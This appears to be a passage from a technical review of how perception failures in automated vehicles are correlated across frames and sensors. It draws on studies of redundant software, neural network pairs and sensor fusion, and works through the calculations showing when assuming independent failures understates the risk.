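Doubling the camera's frame rate hardly helps if misses start and stop at random moments. The same interval then contains nine frames instead of five, and the detector misses all nine with probability 0.0407, compared with 0.0410 for the original five. If misses were independent, the probability would fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹.

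Both hazards can appear in one analysis. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car has a detector and a tracker, which remembers objects between frames. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With the figures above, 14 misses in a row have probability 0.0055, compared with 10⁻¹⁴ if misses were independent. The paper also counts a single miss in the region that matters for safety as hazardous, and for that criterion assuming independence overstates the risk.

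Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, give an extreme example of multiplying failure probabilities as if they were independent. Their detector is right on 99% of images and processes 20 each second, and the car crashes only if the obstacle goes undetected for a full second. They put the probability of a crash at 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If each miss were followed by another with probability 0.8, the answer would be 0.00014. They use the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure to explain why ordinary simulation would never produce a crash. They are more careful in their own model, where the probability of a miss depends on the obstacle's type, position and visibility. They acknowledge that this model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections, whose effects can all last much longer than a second.

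Obstructions can also cause misses in consecutive frames. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) compares random lidar misses with misses from a more realistic sensor model, at similar average rates. In the realistic model, a truck or bus ahead of the automated car can hide the same stretch of road frame after frame. Random misses did less harm to predictions of the surrounding traffic because a vehicle missing from one frame often reappeared in the next.

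### Association in time

Esary and colleagues call a component *associated in time* if its states at any finite set of times are associated. A component that never recovers from failure always has this property. They also prove it for a component that alternates between working and failed states, staying in each for an exponentially distributed time, whatever the two rates and the initial state.

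In discrete time they need an extra condition. Let w be the probability that a hit follows a hit, and m the probability that a miss follows a miss. The condition is

w + m ≥ 1,

which means that a miss is at least as likely after a miss as after a hit. The example satisfies it, with 0.978 + 0.8 = 1.778. The continuous process satisfies it automatically. If its failure and repair rates are λ and μ, then for two moments a time t apart the sum is 1 + e^(−(λ+μ)t).

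To prove the result, we draw two outcomes for each frame in advance, one for use after a hit and one for use after a miss. When w is at least 1 − m, we can draw them so that the outcome after a hit is never the worse of the two. This ordering makes the two outcomes associated, and the pair is independent of all earlier frames. Each frame's state is a non-decreasing function of the previous state and the two outcomes, so association carries over from frame to frame.

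The condition can fail, for example, if a camera alternates between long and short exposures and misses a dark object only in the short ones. If a detector misses 10% of frames but never two in a row, w + m is 0.89. Five consecutive misses are then impossible, and the probability of at least one miss in five frames rises to 0.44. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the probability of five consecutive misses and underestimates the probability of at least one, the reverse of its errors when the condition holds.

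The alternating model suits misses whose causes come and go at random, such as drops on a lens or a loose connection. The proof works one step at a time, so w and m may also change as the car gets closer to the object, provided their sum never falls below 1. The model does not suit a detector that never recognises certain objects, because each further miss makes it more likely that the object is one of them. Suppose a detector never recognises 8% of objects and misses the others independently in 2.2% of frames. It has the same overall miss rate as the detector in the example, and the same probability of 0.8 that one miss follows another, but much longer runs:

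| Consecutive frames | All missed, if misses come and go | All missed, if 8% of objects are never recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 0.0014 | 0.080 |

Both detectors are associated in time, the second because all its frames share the same object type. They have the same probability of at least one miss over any number of frames. An engineer who measured only the miss rate and the dependence between neighbouring frames could calculate the chain's failure probability correctly and still misestimate the probability of twenty misses in a row by a factor of 55.

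Esary and colleagues extend the result to several components. If the components are independent and each is associated in time, then all their states at all times are associated. Treating frames as independent can therefore cause a large error even when two sensors are independent of each other. If a camera and a lidar both behave like the detector in the example, they both miss the same five frames with probability 0.041², or 0.0017, while multiplying all ten miss probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁰.

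### Braking when the dependence is unknown

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, avoid choosing a model of persistence. Their car drives at constant speed along a straight road on which stationary objects sometimes appear. Perception regularly estimates the distance to the nearest object, and the car brakes to a full stop as soon as one estimate falls below a threshold c, which is longer than the braking distance b. If k estimates arrive while the car covers the buffer between c and b, it hits the object only if all k are above c, so the estimates form a redundant set over time.

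The software processes each frame separately, but Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that the sensor data are certainly not independent between frames. They therefore use the limit that holds under any dependence:

P(collision) ≤ the smallest of the k single-frame error probabilities.

For the five-frame example, this limit is 0.1, about 2.4 times the true value, while the independence product is about 4,100 times too low. The engineer does not need to find the best frame, because the error probability of any frame is also an upper limit, as is the average over randomly sampled frames.

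In their illustration, the car meets fewer than one object per 100 km, and the estimate in the last frame before the braking point is wrong with probability below 0.001, so the car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km on average. They calculate that demonstrating a limit of one collision per million km at 90% confidence would take about 16,000 frames and 26,500 km of road data if both underlying rates were half their permitted values. Each data set would then have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is within the permitted value, so if the two are independent, the whole demonstration has only about a 64% chance of success.

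Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the independence product only to argue that a system is unsafe. An overestimate in one frame probably makes an overestimate in the next more likely, so independence is an optimistic assumption. If the collision rate is too high even under independence, the system is unsafe. The five-frame detector would miss a target of one collision per million approaches, because the optimistic calculation gives ten per million. This argument holds only if the errors are positively dependent. They note that the safest pattern would have at most one correct estimate per approach, since a second correct estimate is wasted.

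### Rules that wait for several frames

In that design, a false alarm in any single frame causes an unnecessary emergency stop. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that such stops are harmless, but acknowledge that on a real road they could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. A designer can reduce them by requiring several frames to agree before the vehicle brakes.

In most situations, the system described in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) brakes only after consecutive urgent frames. In simulated crossings, it braked in 1.1% of 71,497 harmless cases but gave no braking command in 24% of the 34,663 cases where braking could have prevented a collision. The results do not show how many of those failures to brake came from waiting for consecutive frames.

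If the car waits for several consecutive detections before braking, a false alarm requires several errors in a row. Assuming independence between frames is then anti-conservative for false alarms if phantom objects persist. If a phantom appears in 0.1% of frames, the probability of three in a row is 10⁻⁹ under independence, but 0.00025 if each phantom lasts into the next frame with probability 0.5. How long a phantom lasts also affects the harm it does. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores persistent phantoms by the total speed the car would lose, and missed objects by the hardest braking they would require.

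The waiting rule also raises the upper limit on how often the car can miss an object. If the car needs two consecutive detections, a detector that misses 10% of frames could fail on up to 20% of five-frame approaches.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a rule of this kind for a camera that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a no-entry sign. The software confirms a sign if it detects it in at least six of 12 images. The probability of failing to confirm a sign must stay below 0.0002 per taxi operation. Treating the images as independent, Pai derives a permitted miss rate of 10% per image, at which the rule fails with probability 0.00005. If misses persisted as in the five-frame example, the rule would fail with probability 0.057, nearly 300 times the target.

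Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but says the calculation only sets the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated data. That works if they test the 12-image rule as a whole. A detector that meets only the per-image requirement may still fall far short of the target. Pai also describes the requirements as the tolerable worst case, because random errors lie between a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong. But for a fixed miss rate of 10%, independence is far from the worst case. A failure requires seven misses, and 12 images contain 1.2 misses on average, so dependence could raise the failure probability to 1.2/7, or 0.17.

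### When an error changes the next input

On the road, a wrong output changes what the car does and therefore the next image, which can make further errors more likely. For instance, if a car misjudges its lane and drifts, the lane markings may leave the camera's view. The earlier argument about errors that pass between modules also applies to frames. If an error in one frame never lowers the probability of an error in any later frame, given the outcomes in the other frames before that later one, the errors are associated.

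Feedback can also create negative dependence, where early misses make a later miss less likely. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when it detects the obstacle. In their synthetic example, the detection probability rises as the car gets closer, from 18% at 50 metres to 50% at 35 metres. If a car starts 50 metres away at 20 m/s and misses the obstacle for a whole second, it ends up 30 metres away, where it misses 38% of frames. If it instead brakes at 8 m/s² throughout that second, it is still 34 metres away, where it misses 48%.

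The early misses still matter despite this recovery. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 metres to stop, so a detection would help only within the next five metres. The number of frames in the redundant set therefore depends on what happened in earlier frames, so a product with a fixed number of factors cannot describe the car's approach.

Cleaveland and colleagues instead follow the car's distance and speed step by step, with a range of possible detection probabilities for each band of distance. They compared the result with 500 simulated approaches using a real image detector, of which 330 ended in a crash. For every band width they tried, their calculated range of crash probabilities contained the 95% confidence interval from the simulations. But the model assumes that, given the car's state, each detection is independent of earlier ones, so it would miss the effect of a reflection lasting several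 frames unless the engineer added the reflection to the state.

In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model how long perception errors last. Their detector switches between modes, such as seeing and missing the car ahead, according to a continuous-time Markov chain, and they derive a condition under which the mean squared control error stays bounded. In a one-dimensional example with invented rates, the control error grows at a rate of 0.5 per second during a miss and shrinks at a rate of 2 per second otherwise. If misses take up 10% of the time, the mean squared error stays bounded when they last half a second on average, but grows without limit when they last two seconds on average. The analysis assumes that the switching rates are known and unaffected by the car's own movement, while in practice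 weather, light and distance can all change them.

Short errors can cause hazards that persistent ones do not. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), detections that alternated between consecutive frames made the braking oscillate in 52.4% of runs, and in 61.2% of runs where another vehicle cut in. A car that missed the object in every frame would not have oscillated this way, so correcting every other frame can make the car's behaviour worse. For this hazard, the frames therefore do not form a coherent system, and neither independence product gives a reliable bound.

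## What measurements of joint failures show, and how much data they need

The most direct test of the independence assumption is to run several modules on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. Knight and Leveson did this for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee argued that separately written programs would tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

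### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program once it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

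The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and six programs never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

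The published counts also show how smaller systems built from these programs would have performed:

| Event, per million inputs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more of the 27 programs fail | 127 | 1,255 |
| Both programs in an average pair fail | 0.36 | 13 |
| At least two programs in an average set of three fail | 1.1 | 37 |
| At least one of the 27 programs fails | 18,800 | 16,500 |

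Assuming independence is anti-conservative for the redundant pair and for voting, but conservative for a chain of all 27 programs. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 19 compared with a single program, but the factor would have been about 640 if failures were independent. The dependence that caused this difference was weak by ordinary standards. Two programs that each fail on 700 inputs in a million and fail together on 13 have a correlation of only about 0.02.

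Advocates of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avižienis's group at UCLA, objected that the programmers were students, that the development process lacked the discipline the method requires, and that the acceptance tests were too weak. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the independence assumption and had never concluded that N-version programming was useless.

The objections are a good reason not to apply the factor of ten to professional software. They are weaker support for assuming independence, because better testing would have removed many of the faults but might not have made the remaining failures independent. The experiment also used random inputs, which may not resemble those a real system would receive, and it counted two programs as failing together even when their wrong outputs differed, although a voter might have noticed that disagreement.

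Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later traced the faults behind the joint failures. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem. In other cases, apparently unrelated mistakes in different algorithms caused failures on the same inputs, so inspecting two programs for similar faults would have missed some of the dependence between their failures.

### Pairs of neural networks

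Gottschalk and colleagues made similar measurements in 2021 with small neural networks that classify images. They used handwritten letters from EMNIST and photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. The two networks in a pair had the same or different training images, numbers of layers, and methods of setting their initial weights. The researchers trained pairs in all eight combinations, ten times each.

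Changing the architecture or the initial weights had almost no effect on the correlation between errors. Using separate training images lowered it from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters, and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs. Statistical tests rejected independence in every combination.

A lower correlation did not mean fewer joint failures, however. The last two columns below follow from the reported averages, if we treat the two networks in a pair as equally accurate:

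| Task and pair | Each network fails | Error correlation | Both fail if independent | Both fail at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, everything shared | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Letters, everything different | 10.4% | 0.58 | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Photographs, everything shared | 27.7% | 0.73 | 7.7% | 22% |
| Photographs, everything different | 33.7% | 0.65 | 11.4% | 26% |

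The networks with separate data made more errors individually, so choosing the pair with the lower correlation would not have improved reliability for letters and would have reduced it for photographs.

The loss of accuracy is puzzling because Gottschalk and colleagues report that every network was trained on half of the images. A network's accuracy should not depend on whether its partner was trained on the same half. Perhaps the networks with shared data were trained on more images than the description suggests. If so, some of the fall in correlation may be due to training on fewer images rather than on separate ones.

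Gottschalk and colleagues also checked whether shared difficulty could explain the dependence. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined uncertainty. If this uncertainty were a complete measure of difficulty, the networks' errors would be nearly uncorrelated within each group. In the most uncertain group, the correlation was still between 0.23 and 0.45. For letters in the three least uncertain groups, it was at least 0.98, so when one network made a confident mistake, the other nearly always did too. Wrongly labelled images could produce the same pattern, because two correct networks would then both count as failing.

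### Training networks to fail on different images

If ordinary training leaves errors correlated, a developer can try to remove the correlation through training. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty, weighted by λ, to the training objective. Whenever one network misclassified an image, the penalty discouraged the other from giving a high probability to the same wrong label.

At a moderate weight of λ = 7.5, the correlation between errors on letters fell to about 0.5, and the pair's combined accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. At λ = 200, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the two networks dropped from over 91% to roughly 72%. Two networks that each fail on 28% of images would both fail on 7.8% even if their errors were independent, which is worse than the 6.5% for an ordinary pair with a correlation of 0.71.

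Another penalty, applied to the correlation itself, made some correlations negative but improved the combined system less than the first penalty did. A developer should therefore train and select pairs for a low joint failure probability, because correlation is a poor substitute when the individual error rates can change.

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors using three-dimensional models of handwritten digits. They rotated each digit to five fixed angles, flattened each view into an image, and gave each of five networks a different view. The average correlation between the networks' errors was about 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five separately trained networks that all saw the same image of a letter.

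| Five networks | Layout | Failure probability if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image of a letter | Redundant set: all five wrong | 0.0006% | 4% |
| Same image of a letter | Chain: at least one wrong | 38% | 15% |
| Different views of a digit | Redundant set: all five wrong | 0.09% | 3% |
| Different views of a digit | Chain: at least one wrong | 76% | 61% |

The table's figures for independent failures are calculated from the networks' individual accuracies. (For the letters, Gottschalk and colleagues give a 32% chance that five independent networks would all be right, but accuracies above 90% imply at least 59%.) The networks with different views were each wrong about a quarter of the time, against 9% for the letter networks, yet all five failed together slightly less often than the five letter networks did. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests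 that different inputs reduced joint failures more than different training did. Penalising shared errors brought no further benefit once the views differed.

These results apply only partly to vehicles. The networks had two or three convolutional layers, making them much smaller than current perception models, and they classified single objects instead of finding them in traffic. Their error rates of 9% to 34% are also far above the rates a safety case needs. A correlation measured at such high error rates may not hold when failures are a thousand times rarer, because the remaining failures may have different causes.

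Rotated views are also an imperfect stand-in for real sensors. A badly drawn digit is misleading in every view, whereas a radar may detect a pedestrian in a dark coat whom a camera misses. But the toy sensors don't share weather, a power supply or a clock, as real ones can, so the correlation between real sensors could be lower or higher than 0.24. The experiments are good evidence against assuming independence merely because teams trained two networks separately, but they give little indication of how large the dependence is in a car.

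### Showing that a correlation is low enough

An engineer could try to measure the correlation for the actual modules. Suppose a redundant pair may fail with probability at most p_tol, and each of its two modules fails with probability √p_tol. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, the pair fails with probability of about

p_tol + ρ√p_tol.

The independence product is therefore roughly right only if ρ is at most about √p_tol, and at that value it is half the true joint failure probability. For a tolerance of one in a million, the engineer has to show that ρ is at most 0.001.

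Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much data this takes in the best case, when the true correlation is zero. An estimate from N demands then has a standard error of about 1/√N. To keep the upper confidence limit at or below √p_tol, the engineer needs

N ≥ z² / p_tol,

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided confidence level of 95%. Since z² is about 2.7, a tolerance of one in a million requires 2.7 million demands. Testing the pair directly takes about 3/p_tol, or 3 million.

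The close agreement is expected because a redundant pair fails exactly when both modules fail. Once the individual failure probabilities are known, the correlation depends only on the joint failure probability, so measuring the correlation and testing the pair are the same test.

The figure of 2.7 million is also too low. If the modules are independent, that many demands will produce about three joint failures, too few for the normal approximation behind the formula. An exact calculation using failure counts gives a more realistic test size. Suppose the true joint failure probability is one in a million and the engineer wants to show with 95% confidence that it is no more than two in a million. A test of 11 million demands that allows up to 14 joint failures meets this standard, and the pair has an 85% chance of passing.

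Refuting independence can require much less data. Take the earlier pair of modules that each fail with probability 0.001 and, with a correlation of 0.01, fail together on 11 demands in a million instead of one. In 500,000 demands, the expected number of joint failures is 0.5 under independence and 5.5 with this correlation. Three or more joint failures would occur less than 2% of the time under independence, but 91% of the time with this correlation. A test of this size can therefore expose a serious dependence, but seeing no joint failures would be only weak evidence that the product of the two failure probabilities is accurate.

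Testing the modules separately still takes less data than testing the pair if the correlation ρ is low but not negligible. When ρ is much larger than the modules' failure probabilities, the pair fails about ρ times as often as one module. With ρ = 0.01, each module can therefore fail about 100 times as often as the pair is allowed to. In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, this reduces the 1.5 trillion frames needed for a direct test to 15 billion, or 37 billion after allowing for separate tests of the two networks. With the correlations they measured, the number of frames would fall by a factor of ten at most.

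Joint failures are also hard to find. A developer can search recordings for moments when the camera and the lidar disagree, and pay people to label only those. But if both sensors miss the same pedestrian, both report an empty road, so this search misses the event that matters for a redundant pair. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest using stronger networks to label recordings automatically and checking a smaller set by hand. That would help only if the stronger networks do not make the same errors as the networks under test.

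### The case for near-independence

Since exact independence is so hard to show, a safety argument might rely on something weaker. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose such a condition. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They call two failures *one-sided c-approximately independent* if

P(F_1 ∩ F_2) ≤ c p_1p_2.

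The condition limits only how much more often the modules fail together than independence predicts. Independent and negatively dependent failures both satisfy it with c = 1.

The design has three sensing subsystems that use different technologies, and each classifies the current situation as dangerous or safe. The car acts on the majority result. A *miss* is a dangerous situation classified as safe, and a *ghost* is a safe one classified as dangerous.

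The majority can miss a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each does so with probability at most p, adding the three pairs gives a limit of 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, so

P(miss or ghost) ≤ 6cp².

With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target of one dangerous sensing error per billion hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ examples are enough to validate the subsystems separately, whereas a direct test would need about 10⁹.

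The first figure is right only as an order of magnitude. A lemma in the same paper explains why 1/p samples are too few to verify a failure probability of p, since an inadequate system would often pass. At p = 10⁻⁵, a subsystem has about a 37% chance of completing 100,000 hours without a failure. The following figures give 95% confidence in the whole claim, which covers misses and ghosts for all three subsystems:

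| c | Permitted p per hour, for misses and for ghosts | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000013 | 370,000 |
| 10 | 0.0000041 | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 0.0000013 | 3.7 million |
| 1,000 | 0.00000041 | 12 million |

The best argument for the approach is that the required data grow only with the square root of c. Even if c is 100, meaning that two subsystems fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts, the test takes 3.7 million hours, compared with 3 billion for a direct test. An engineer who could establish even a loose upper bound on c would still cut the test time by a factor of several hundred.

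### What would establish c

The table treats c as a constant, but c usually changes when the subsystems improve. By the earlier calculation for a redundant pair, c rises from 11 to 1,001 if each subsystem's failure probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 while the correlation stays at 0.01. A value measured on an early prototype may therefore be far too low for the finished product.

A shared cause has the same effect. Suppose a rare kind of slush blinds two of the three subsystems once in 100 million hours. Voting then fails at least ten times as often as the target permits, however good the subsystems are otherwise, because the product cp² never falls below 10⁻⁸. This cause makes c about 100 at p = 10⁻⁵ and about 10,000 at p = 10⁻⁶.

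We can learn almost nothing about c from the subsystem tests. If two subsystems complete the 370,000 hours in the first row of the table without failing together, their joint failure probability is at most 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence, which limits c to about 48,000. But c is already limited to 1/p, or about 77,000, without any data on joint failures, because two subsystems can't fail together more often than either one fails. Showing from driving data that c is at most 1 for one pair would take about 18 billion hours, six times as long as a direct test of the whole system.

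The unit of time matters too. A subsystem can miss a danger only when there is one. Let q be the share of hours with a dangerous situation, and suppose no hour has more than one. If a subsystem misses with probability p per hour, it misses with probability p/q per dangerous situation. Two subsystems that fail independently within each situation then fail together with probability

q × (p/q)² = p²/q

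per hour, so c is 1/q. With one dangerous situation in 100 hours, c is 100 although the sensors are independent whenever it matters. With many dangerous situations in every hour, c can instead be below 1. An engineer should therefore define c for misses per encounter, and convert to hours only after combining the subsystems.

Road data cannot establish c, so the case rests on the physical reasons that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give. Radar works well in bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras work less well in bad weather but do not react to such objects. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the two sensors to make different errors. The camera might miss an object, while the lidar might report a ghost because its pulses reflect from particles in the air. The analysis counts misses and ghosts separately,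 so these errors would not coincide in either category.

They add that ghost detections in fog would do little harm, because a lidar disturbed by fog would report that high speeds are dangerous, so the car would already be driving slowly when it braked for one.

These are sensible reasons to expect fewer joint failures, but none of them gives a number for c. The argument about fog also assumes that lidar errs by reporting ghosts. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2026 taxonomy of camera, lidar and radar faults, fog weakens laser signals and shortens a lidar's range. The lidar can then miss a distant object that the camera also misses. It may report an empty road instead of a ghost, so the car has no reason to slow down unless other software notices the poor visibility.

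### Shared faults of real sensors

Recent research on vehicle sensors has catalogued shared causes of failure more than it has counted joint failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues report one of the few recent measurements, a correlation of 0.92, but it is for two agents running the same language model, which is closer to copying a program than to adding a different sensor. Werling and colleagues' 2025 example has three sensors but uses hypothetical encounters.

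The 2026 taxonomy sorts faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic faults. A synergistic fault is an interaction of several causes, such as fog combined with a misalignment between camera and lidar. Either might be tolerable alone, but together they can prevent the software from matching the two sensors' data.

At least ten entries in the list apply to all three sensor types, including rain, snow and ice, airborne dust, dirty covers, misaligned mountings, wrong time stamps and crashed device drivers. An engineer can use the list to challenge a claim of independence, but has to distinguish faults that can occur in any sensor from faults that affect several sensors at once. Heavy rain reaches every sensor on the car, while water leaking into the camera's housing affects only the camera, unless the lidar has the same defective seal.

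The review of validation methods by Betschinske and colleagues assesses how far a developer can use redundancy to shorten road tests. Redundancy gets the top rating, on a three-level scale they describe as subjective, for its clear mathematical effect and for needing no major further research. It gets the middle rating for threats to validity, mainly because an analysis may overlook shared failure modes, and the lowest for use on a system whose internal design is unknown. A regulator, or a car maker that buys a sealed perception unit, would therefore find it hard to check whether redundancy justifies shorter road tests. None of the ten approaches in the review can fully replace road testing.

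Betschinske and colleagues also describe work by Berk and others, who derived requirements for single sensors from a requirement on the whole perception system. They compared a binomial model, in which sensors fail independently, with a *beta-binomial* model, which is Eckhardt and Lee's shared-difficulty model with a beta distribution for the difficulty.

Take three sensors that each fail with probability 0.001, with a correlation of 0.01 between any two. The beta-binomial model gives these results:

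| Event | Binomial model | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| Two given sensors fail | 0.000001 | 0.000011 |
| All three fail | 0.000000001 | 0.00000023 |
| Two-out-of-three voting fails | 0.000003 | 0.000033 |

The model is convenient but restrictive because one extra parameter determines every joint probability. It gives all three sensors the same failure probability and every pair the same correlation, and it cannot represent negative dependence. These are strong assumptions for a camera, a lidar and a radar. The engineer still needs data to estimate the correlation, and has to rely on the beta distribution for the probability of a triple failure, because triple failures are too rare to test it.

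Testing under chosen conditions can reduce the data needed. Suppose wet snow covers the sensors on one demand in 10,000, and the engineer wants to show that the snow adds no more than one joint failure per million demands. The sensors must then fail together on no more than 1% of snowy demands. About 300 snowy demands without a joint failure would show this with 95% confidence, but ordinary driving would take about 3 million demands to include that many snowy ones.

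The toolkit published with the taxonomy could help with such tests. Its 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) add artificial faults to recorded data at four levels of severity. It can also produce bursts of consecutive faulty frames, and it labels every affected frame. An engineer could apply matching snow faults to synchronised recordings from all three sensors and count how often the detectors fail together.

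The result would depend on how the engineer matched the severity of snow on the camera with its severity on the lidar. The count would be higher if severe snow always affected both sensors together than if the two levels varied separately, so the engineer would need recordings of real snow to choose between these assumptions. The share of snowy demands also has to come from road data. Betschinske and colleagues give low ratings for validity and readiness to a related method, which selects test routes that produce many critical events. A snow test gives no information about the slush, dazzling reflections or software faults that might cause the other joint failures.
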